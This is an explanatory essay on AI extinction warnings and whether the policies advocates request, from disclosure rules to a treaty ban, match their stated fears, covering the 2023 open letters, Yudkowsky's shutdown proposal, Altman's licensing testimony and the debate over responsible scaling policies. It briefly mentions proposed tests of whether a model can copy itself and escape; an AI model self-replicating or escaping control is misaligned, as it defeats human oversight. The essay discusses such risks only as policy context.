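# Extinction warnings and the size of the policies AI safety advocates ask for

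## What is claimed, what is asked for, and the two objections

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence say it could cause human extinction. The policies they want from governments range from laws that make AI companies publish their safety procedures to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Campaigners call a specific action they want from a government or company a "policy ask", or an "ask".

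Since 2023, AI safety advocates have met objections to the size of the policies they ask for. Those who ask for little hear that nobody who believed the extinction warning would settle for so little, while those who ask for a lot hear that they sound extreme and will discredit the warning. An advocate who changes the request to answer one objection becomes more open to the other.

### The extinction claim

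In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

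The statement gave no probability, but individuals have given widely different ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, that the chance is effectively zero. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites Hinton at between 10% and 50%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and now warns about AI full-time, at about 80%. Researchers still at AI companies have also given estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance at more than 10%, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving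 systems despite safety risk*.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of the wider field, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Participants were asked to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median participant gave 5% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the mean was 9%. About 58% gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Each participant also received one of three more direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

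The answers behind these averages vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% on the direct question with the most respondents (1,321). Grace and colleagues cite lower estimates from other groups in a 2022 exercise, where superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%.

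A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed to its 15% response rate, since researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened it. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups they compared. This eases the concern a little, but it cannot show that worried and unworried researchers answered equally often. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, includes another objection, to framing the questions around extinction. Four differently worded questions in the survey produced similar answers, but all four mentioned extinction, so the similarity doesn't settle this objection.

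The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI, and concluded that existential threat was not their main worry. This is compatible with the extinction estimates, because a person can put the risk at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which 86% of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI researchers commonly seem to put the risk of extinction at 5% or 10%, but most don't seem preoccupied with it.

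### The range of asks

Six kinds of ask recur in the debate, from the smallest to the largest:

| Ask | What would happen | What developers could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Developers publish safety procedures or test results, or report incidents | Train and release any model |
| Mandatory testing | Developers or outside testers must run safety tests | Release a model whatever the results |
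| Power to block release | A regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market | Train any model, and release those the regulator allows |
| Pacing | Developers slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up | Go on improving models, more slowly |
| Pause | Developers stop training more capable models for a time | Use existing models, and resume later |
| Prohibition by treaty | States ban the development of superintelligence, for good or until stated conditions hold | Build AI below the treaty's limits |

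The order is rough, since a regulator that refused most releases would restrain developers more than a pause of a few weeks. The bigger difference is between blocking releases and pacing. Disclosure, testing and a power to block apply to one model at a time and don't limit how fast the field moves. Pacing, a pause and a prohibition do limit that speed, so they work only if rivals act together.

Actual requests often fall between the rows. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had published a grim forecast in 2025, proposed delaying superintelligence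 until 2040. That is far longer than an ordinary pause, but it is not a prohibition. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the group thinks people can postpone superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

### The charge of insincerity

The charge of insincerity reasons from the size of the ask to the beliefs of the person who makes it. Nate Soares, who himself warns of extinction, has stated it in connection with a Californian bill. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

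1. The advocate says that AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction.
2. The advocate asks only for a small measure, such as a disclosure rule.
3. That measure would barely reduce the chance of extinction.
4. Anyone who believed in such a danger would ask for a measure large enough to deal with it.
5. Therefore the advocate does not believe in the danger.

The first two premises are usually a matter of record. The third may be true of a disclosure rule on its own but false of what the rule later makes possible. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which is false as a universal statement because people who fear something often ask for less than would remove it, for instance when they expect a refusal. A careful critic will fall back on a weaker claim that is harder to dismiss: someone who believed the warning would be much less likely to ask for so little than someone who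 did not.

Critics usually allege a motive as well. Alexander, who rejects the whole line of argument, lists three that commentators attribute to AI companies: hyping their product, since anything so dangerous must be powerful; distracting from present harms; and regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to serve themselves. The open letters of 2023 drew similar accusations. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records that detractors accused signatories of trying to "moat out" competitors, and that the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference".

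A small policy request fits the theory that AI companies warn of extinction for publicity, since the warning alone would achieve that. It counts somewhat against the theory that they want regulatory capture, because a company with that aim would want a heavier rule, such as a licence too expensive for small rivals, and a light disclosure rule would serve it badly. Critics often make both accusations together.

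*Measuring the Machine* also reports an objection from Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, that is more about what the signatories do than what they ask for. Some of the most prominent signatories ran AI companies and could have stopped their own work without asking anybody. This is harder to answer than a complaint that a bill is too modest, because it doesn't depend on what a legislature would accept. The usual answer is competition, and the employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure explains why a company would keep going, but not why its chief executive would ask the government for little.

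### The worry about sounding extreme

The other objection concerns how listeners react. Many consider a worldwide ban outside the Overton window, the range of policies a person can propose in public without seeming absurd. Listeners who dismiss the proposal may also dismiss the speaker and the warning. If so, even an advocate who fears extinction has a reason to ask for less.

Some testimony suggests that people in the industry reason this way. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. This is one person's account, and it describes how people word a warning, not how much they ask for. Academics have an older reason for caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces it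 to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising and researchers learned to avoid speculative claims.

Whether a proposal sounds extreme depends on who hears it. Most Americans don't seem to find slowing AI development extreme. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that about 60% supported a six-month pause in 2023. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls in which between 55% and 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. However, a September 2026 poll that CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans favoured slowing development but not stopping it. The limit of what the American public finds acceptable therefore probably lies somewhere between the two. Officials are a different audience, and Hendrix notes that the Trump administration has rejected calls for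 a slowdown.

The two objections imply opposite effects on listeners. If the charge of insincerity is right, a small request makes them believe the warning less, whereas if the worry about sounding extreme is right, a large request does. Both could be true of different audiences, or of a single audience that finds the warning most believable when the request is moderate.

### Other reasons for a small ask

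Disbelief is one explanation of a small ask. There are at least five others, and most of them are compatible with complete sincerity.

An advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and expects great benefits from AI can warn about extinction and still oppose a ban in order to keep the benefits. The 2023 survey suggests that such mixed views are common. In it, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, assuming that any change of speed affected all projects equally. Only 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 39% preferred faster progress. Respondents did not have to consider rivals pulling ahead, and they were answering a survey rather than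 lobbying, so infeasibility and tactics can't easily explain the result. However, the totals do not show whether the people who gave extinction a 10% chance were the ones who wanted slower progress. Opinion may also have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

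A low estimate of extinction risk does not by itself justify asking for only small policies. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, argues that an outcome as bad as extinction deserves special attention, if only to make sure that its probability is infinitesimal. Someone who accepts an estimate of 2% but supports only small policies must also think that larger ones would be too burdensome or would not work.

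Doubt about which rule would help is a separate explanation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the remedies, and predicts that for now their answers would be contradictory, with no clear majority. An advocate can be confident about the danger but unsure which policy would reduce it, and might reasonably start by asking for information. Large warnings also appear alongside moderate remedies in research that sells no AI product. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic between 2025 and 2030, and the paper calls for regulation, liability, mandatory insurance, transparency and monitoring. However, its threshold for a catastrophe, for example a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is far below extinction.

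Others want more but think they cannot get it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recounts that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development at the World Economic Forum in 2026 but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. One expert told CNA, in *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), that such a deal could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. A small request may also be a planned first step. Bengio notes that laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take years, if not decades, to put in place, which is a reason to start on the preliminaries early. *Pacing the Frontier* fits this pattern because pacing an industry first requires the tools to do it.

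The last explanation, commercial interest, comes closest to the charge. An executive can believe the warning and still ask for less because investors would object to anything more. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024 that something like this had happened to the founders of AI companies as investors, lawyers and regulators began to put pressure on them. In 2015, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence, but he said in 2023 that he did not think everyone would go extinct. Lovely allows that Altman and others may really have changed their minds.

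An outsider can sometimes tell these explanations apart. Someone who thinks a treaty is infeasible can say what they would sign if other countries signed too, and someone who is asking for a first step can name the second. If the explanation is commercial interest, the company's policy requests should shrink over time as it grows.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a small ask ought to change a listener's mind. Suppose that a listener thinks an advocate 70% likely to be sincere, and thinks that an insincere advocate would make a small ask 80% of the time. Let *s* be the probability, in the listener's opinion, that a sincere advocate would make a small ask. The advocate then makes one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the listener's new belief:

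P(sincere, given a small ask) = 0.7*s* / (0.7*s* + 0.3 × 0.8)

If the listener thinks that sincere advocates make small asks 60% of the time, the probability that this advocate is sincere is 0.42 / 0.66, or about 64%, so the small ask has barely changed the listener's opinion. If the listener thinks that they do so only 10% of the time, the probability is 0.07 / 0.31, or about 23%, and the listener now thinks the advocate is probably a fraud. Both listeners started with the same opinion of the advocate and heard the same request, and they differ only in what they think a sincere person would ask for.

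At *s* = 80%, the small ask does not change the listener's belief in the advocate's sincerity, and above that it raises it slightly. The result also depends on the figure for insincere advocates. A listener who suspects regulatory capture might expect an insincere company to make a small ask only 40% of the time. With *s* at 60%, that listener's belief in sincerity would rise to about 78%.

Low estimates, doubts about the remedy, infeasibility and planned first steps are all reasons to set *s* higher. A critic who makes the charge has to argue that these reasons are rare among people who believe the warning, and repeating that the request is small does not show that they are.

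### Insincerity and unseriousness

The example leaves out advocates who believe the claim but don't act on it, who may be common. They are unserious, but not insincere, because they do believe what they say. Bengio has this unseriousness in mind when he observes that many decision-makers now know that AI might pose existential risks, and asks how willing they are to take "unconventional steps". So does Coxon, who warned on leaving Anthropic that the industry had not internalized the "civilizational stakes" (reported by Chivers (2026) in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes a milder form among academics, some of whom reply when asked that AI will surely surpass humans at every cognitive task soon, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Their belief is about capability, not extinction, but the gap between what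 they say and what they do is similar.

A stranger reason people might not act on the belief that AI could kill everyone is that they don't think extinction would be a disaster. According to several of Lovely's sources, the Google co-founder Larry Page thinks that AI could kill everyone and has dismissed efforts to prevent it as "sentimental nonsense". If the report is accurate, Page holds this view and is neither insincere nor unserious.

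The invented numbers can also cover unseriousness. The 70% chance of sincerity is split into 40% for a serious advocate and 30% for an unserious one. A serious advocate is assumed to make a small ask 20% of the time, and an unserious or insincere one 80% of the time. After a small ask, the chance that the advocate is sincere falls from 70% to 57%, while the chance that the advocate is serious falls from 40% to 14%. On these assumptions, the request is much stronger evidence about whether the advocate will act on the danger than about whether the advocate believes in it.

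The two failings also call for different responses. A listener who concludes that an advocate is insincere should give the warning little weight as testimony. If the advocate seems unserious instead, the listener has no such reason to discount the warning, but should look elsewhere for advice on what to do about it.

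## The open letters of 2023: a six-month pause, a shutdown and no request

Within nine weeks in the spring of 2023, people who feared advanced AI published three short texts. They called for a six-month pause in one and a worldwide shutdown in another, and made no request in the third. Bengio signed both the pause letter and the statement with no request, so the size of the request must have depended on something besides the signer's fears.

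### A pause on the largest training runs

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. According to Fortune (2023), its co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, formerly of Skype. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not arrange this quickly.

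Companies could keep selling their existing models and continue most other AI research. The letter did not define "more powerful", but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The institute wanted AI companies and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outsiders would then audit the protocols. It pointed to a precedent in biology, where scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA and agreed on rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The letter's other demands included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for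 safety research. The institute admitted that these would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It does not seem to have claimed that six months was enough to make AI safe, but it hoped that a pause would create the political will for these measures.

The letter does not mention extinction. It warns of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". People with quite different worries could sign it, and some who did sign did not want the pause. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told a Senate hearing that May that he had signed "spiritually, not literally". According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Marcus wanted companies to stop deploying models to a hundred million people without outside review, but was not sure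 they needed to stop training them. He agreed with a senator that a pause was unrealistic, and had signed to call attention to the problem. A signature on a letter that makes a large request is therefore weak evidence that the signer wants what it requests.

### Yudkowsky's shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He had been warning about superhuman AI for two decades, and his institute later drafted a treaty to halt it. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he said that the six-month pause was better than none and that he respected those who had signed. But he thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it".

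Yudkowsky thought that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the obvious outcome was that everyone on Earth would die. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 level, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half that long. On that estimate, a six-month pause would provide about one-sixtieth of the time needed. He thought the work had to be right on the first serious attempt, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure, as engineers normally do.

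He then listed what he thought governments would need to do:

- Stop all new large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
- Shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train the most powerful models, and track every GPU sold.
- Cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms become more efficient.
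- Sign multinational agreements at once, so that prohibited work does not move abroad.
- If a country outside the agreement builds a cluster, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
- Make it explicit in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will run some risk of such an exchange to prevent large training runs.

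The only exception he considered was for AI trained purely on problems in biology, and he would have dropped that if it complicated matters.

Yudkowsky's list is long because each measure closes a gap left by another. A ban in one country would push the work elsewhere, a fixed cap would become less effective as algorithms improved, and a treaty without enforcement would leave non-members free to build. He asked for all of these measures because, if one training run anywhere could kill everyone, a ban with gaps would only delay extinction.

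"When your policy ask is that large", Yudkowsky wrote, it can succeed only if policymakers realise that business as usual will kill their own children. On this view, an advocate who softens the warning to sound reasonable removes the only reason anyone could have to agree. This is the opposite of the worry about sounding extreme, and it assumes that listeners can be persuaded to share something close to his certainty. He took some hope from friends' reports that outsiders tended to respond, when they first heard of the risk, that maybe nobody should build such a thing. He thought those people deserved an honest account of what stopping would take.

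Two days later he added that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal, and that he had spent twenty years trying to find alternatives to it. He was describing what he thought would be enough rather than asking for what he might get.

His argument depends on how likely extinction is, as well as on how bad it would be. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article, in a copy on the forum LessWrong, illustrated this with air travel. Suppose that a safe flight is worth 10 units, that dying costs 1,000, and that the passenger survives with probability *x*. The flight is worth taking only if

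10*x* − 1000(1 − *x*) > 0

which requires *x* to be above about 99%. With the same values, anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI above about 1% should want to slow down. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey would qualify. However, the sum leaves out what enforcement would cost, so it supports a slowdown without supporting airstrikes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a moratorium would halve the chance of extinction and that a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90%, the moratorium would lower it by 45 percentage points, so they should accept it unless enforcement would raise the chance of nuclear war by more than 90 points. For someone at 5%, the survey's median, the reduction is 2.5 points and the limit is 5, or lower after counting any benefits of AI that the moratorium would delay. Both people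 believe that AI might kill everyone, but the second would have to be much more confident that enforcement would stay peaceful before supporting Yudkowsky's list.

### Was it a call for violence?

Vice claimed in a headline that Yudkowsky preferred nuclear war to advanced AI. It objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical death by AI more than the nuclear war his measures might cause. Other critics accused him of calling for violence, or even for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign a treaty.

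Yudkowsky replied in two notes now included in online copies of the TIME article. In the first, on 30 March, he argued that all law rests on force, since people who defy a law go to jail, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He said he had stated these consequences openly so that opponents could argue that they were too severe. He also said that he was proposing lawful force, not unlawful force by individuals, and warned that critics who blurred the two might encourage actual terrorism.

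In the second note, he responded to the nuclear reading by saying that he meant a conventional strike, and that the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation by the country under attack. He wanted allied countries to announce in advance what they would fight over, because he blamed both world wars on a lack of clarity about this. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and that threatening a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent.

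Yudkowsky is right that the article does not propose nuclear strikes. Vice's headline is closer to the text, since he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The argument over "violence" was largely about what the word means. One LessWrong commenter, who sympathised with his frankness, pointed out that a police shooting can be legal, and even right, and still be violent. The commenter thought that anyone who wants such a treaty to work supports violent enforcement if diplomacy fails.

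The pause letter also provided for a government moratorium, which courts and police would have had to enforce, but it did not describe that enforcement. Yudkowsky sounded more extreme partly because he did describe how his shutdown would be enforced. He also asked for more than the institute had, because he wanted governments to be willing to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike.

### A warning with no request

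The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement of 30 May comes closest to a policy when it says that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority". CNN (2023) reported that David Krueger, an AI professor at Cambridge, had the idea for the statement. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said it was short because he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular risks or remedies. He said a long list of possible interventions "dilutes the message".

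He also wanted the statement to show that concern was widespread. He told Roose that many people in AI expressed fears privately, while even their colleagues assumed that only a handful of "doomers" existed. The statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. He told ABC, for *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". A statement can serve both purposes without proposing a policy.

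Hendrycks gained signatures from the heads of three leading AI companies, whereas the pause letter had attracted few from such firms. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists people who wrote standard AI textbooks, professors from Chinese universities, and academics who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Many of the signatories would probably have refused to sign a list of 30 interventions, and some would probably have refused to endorse even one.

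Because the statement made no request, readers had to guess what the signatories wanted. Gizmodo wrote that what anyone should do about the danger was "entirely unsettled". Ryan Calo, a law professor writing in Undark, asked what action to mitigate the risk would look like, and guessed at vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. He argued that all of this would be cheap compared with repairing the harm that AI was already doing to workers and the environment.

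The Center for AI Safety had views on policy but kept them out of the statement. In the press release, Hendrycks said the danger needed as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. A week later, the center used its newsletter to endorse two proposals from the AI Now Institute, which works on AI's present harms. One would make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, and the other would let humans override automated decisions. The center explained that different AI risks share solutions and that it hoped to build a broad coalition. It did not claim that these two measures would prevent extinction. Still, a critic who compared them with the effort Hendrycks called for would have found the kind of gap that prompts the charge of insincerity.

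### The charge against company leaders

Signing committed nobody to anything, so critics looked at what the signatories were doing. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology that frightened them. Goudarzi wrote that people have little control over a tsunami but do have control over AI, so if it causes existential worry, "maybe it's time to put the brakes on". The article also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and biased systems.

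Calo thought most of the signatories were genuinely worried, but wanted to know "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He suspected both hype and distraction, since companies have to do less about a far-off threat than about present harms. According to CNN, Hendrycks answered the complaint about distraction by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "yes/and", not "either/or". Calo's response to this kind of argument was that money and attention are finite, and that the statement itself used the word "priority".

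The most careful version of the charge came from Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They asked whether the signatories thought that existing AI systems, or their immediate successors, might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the company leaders should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments, and the researchers should call for existing systems to be eliminated rather than try to make them safe.

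But Lazar and colleagues did not conclude that the signatories were lying. They thought most signatories expected runaway AI only after some major scientific advance that nobody could predict. They therefore considered harms already under way more urgent, and "global priority" the wrong description. On this reading, the missing demand for a shutdown is evidence of when the signatories expected the danger, but little evidence of whether they believed in it.

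### Altman's licensing proposal

Sam Altman's Senate testimony, two weeks before he signed the statement, fits this reading well. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us", and to name two or three reforms. As Hendrix records, Altman proposed a new agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, including tests of whether it can copy itself and escape.

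Altman told another senator that training compute would be the easiest threshold for licensing, but that he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He did not think the models of 2023 needed licensing, but wanted it in place as companies approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. Roose reported that Altman and two other OpenAI executives also suggested an international safety body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency in a blog post that month.

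An agency of this kind could keep a dangerous model off the market. It might also have been able to stop a training run, since Altman spoke in his opening remarks of licensing "development and release". This is far more than a disclosure rule, so critics in 2023 could not base the charge against Altman on how little he asked for. He also asked for more than IBM wanted. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, gave no warning of extinction. She preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and told the senators that she did not think a new agency was needed.

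However, a large request from a company raises suspicion of regulatory capture. Lazar and colleagues wrote that the rules the industry leaders had proposed "would further cement their power". Gizmodo shared the suspicion, and noted that Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned AI rules, then backed down. At the hearing, Altman said that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that the rules should leave room for start-ups and open-source developers. Rules that applied only above a threshold would spare small companies until they tried to catch up with OpenAI.

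Whittaker objected that company leaders could simply have stopped their own work, and her objection applied no matter what rules they asked for. The Future of Life Institute accepted the usual answer, that competition kept them from stopping, and suggested that company leaders would like a pause but felt pressure to continue. Yet the institute asked in its letter for all the key actors to stop together, and Altman still turned it down.

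He told the senators that the letter framed the issue wrongly, because what mattered was audits and safety standards, "not a calendar clock pause". He asked whether companies would pause for another six months after the first six. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, and that he saw nothing that made him afraid to train the next model. As Lazar and colleagues had guessed, the reason he gave was that the danger had not arrived, rather than competition.

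Warning about later systems is consistent with wanting a licensing agency in place before they exist. The weak point in Altman's answer is that the institute wanted the pause partly to write the kind of safety standards that he said should come first. By his own account of OpenAI's plans, agreeing to the pause would not have delayed GPT-5 by much, if at all.

Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI in his testimony, complained that Altman would not name his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction. Marcus later vouched for him, telling the senators that from the next seat Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". Anyone comparing Altman's warning with his request had to combine his mid-May testimony, which made a detailed request but gave only a vague warning, with the stark warning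 at the end of the month, which included no request.

The licensing proposal did not last. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that "none of this is rocket science" and that America should keep doing what had worked, testimony that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his in 2023. The change is consistent with commercial interest shaping his requests as OpenAI grew, but a new political climate or a real change of mind could also explain it. By the autumn of 2026, however, heads of AI companies were asking for more again.

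### Outside researchers

Most of this argument does not apply to people who don't run an AI company. They have no data centre to shut down and no licence to protect them. They also have less of a marketing motive, although Calo thought that AI scientists also gain when their work seems important. Only the other half of Lazar and colleagues' test applies to them, which is that researchers who expect imminent extinction should call for an end to existing AI systems.

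Yudkowsky had come close to passing that test two months earlier, and critics had accused him of inciting violence. Bengio had asked for less than Yudkowsky, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) records that he signed the call for a pause, and the Future of Life Institute had consulted him while drafting it. Hinton had left his job at Google that May to speak more freely about the dangers, which someone only pretending to worry would have little reason to do.

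The extinction statement did not show these differences. Altman, who had just told the Senate that a pause was the wrong idea, signed the same 22 words as Bengio, who had publicly asked for one. Critics who wanted to know whether either man's requests matched his fears had to look at his other statements.

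## The 2023 dispute over asking only for what seems feasible

In March 2023, Yudkowsky complained that the pause letter asked for too little, but he respected the people who signed it. Seven months later, Leahy and Alfour (2023) made a similar complaint with much less respect. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they accused many people in AI safety of wanting AI progress to stop and hiding it from the public. Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI safety company where Gabriel Alfour also worked, and later campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

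The charge of insincerity usually comes from sceptics, but Leahy and Alfour feared AI. After talking to many advocates in private, they concluded that the advocates feared it too but were hiding how much they wanted done about it.

### Four steps to a small ask

Leahy and Alfour had discussed pauses with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. Too many of them, they wrote, reasoned roughly as follows:

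1. Stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be best, but it can't be done.
2. So I will push for something achievable, even though it falls short.
3. If I voice a belief or a policy outside the Overton window, people will take my achievable proposals less seriously.
4. So I will choose my words tactically, while avoiding outright lies.

The first two steps are ordinary politics. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That isn't dishonest unless the campaigner elsewhere misrepresents their preference for $20.

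Leahy and Alfour objected more to the last two steps. In their view, hiding a belief "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention. They also thought it was a bad strategy. They argued that advocates who feel trapped by the Overton window are holding it in place themselves, because each one who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next to speak.

Leahy and Alfour imagined that the first to speak would be the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Both would announce that in a sane world AGI progress should stop, and that if it didn't, there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. Safety staff at AI companies would repeat the message, followed by any company leaders who agreed. Leahy and Alfour admitted that the first people to speak would suffer for it personally.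 Nate Soares later made a similar argument for bluntness.

### Responsible scaling policies

Their main example of a misleadingly small request was the responsible scaling policy, or RSP. Under an RSP, a developer commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reaches a stated danger level, the developer must add the matching safeguards before going further, and pause if it can't. An RSP is therefore a conditional pause, which restricts a developer only once the tests find that level of danger.

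Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* (2023), he argued that good RSPs could dramatically reduce risk. He thought that even preliminary ones, such as Anthropic's, created urgency around protective measures and made a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready in time. He did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, partly because some developers would probably not adopt them.

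In the discussion that followed, Christiano explained that the tenfold reduction in risk he had spoken of assumed international regulation as well. He added that very good RSPs would amount to a much longer pause if making AI safe proved extremely difficult. A reader replied that "very good" was ambiguous, since perfect rules that every developer followed perfectly would of course reduce the risk. People who defended RSPs in 2023 were thus mostly defending measures stricter than any company had adopted.

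ARC had described its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour thought this made a moratorium look like one of two unreasonable extremes. They complained that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also used his company's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. In meetings, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them and that there was an acceptable way to keep building larger models.

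Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that calling a policy a pragmatic middle ground does not imply that nothing better exists. Joe Collman, another commenter, thought that the phrase still suggested that a pause wasn't worth discussing. He wrote that ARC had argued that RSPs were practical but had not compared the risks of the alternatives, and that a practical measure that predictably led to more risk would not be pragmatic. Greenblatt agreed that ARC should have noted that its conclusion wasn't obvious. Many of the concerns that Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) were about the term itself, because he had seen other terms in AI safety change their meaning.

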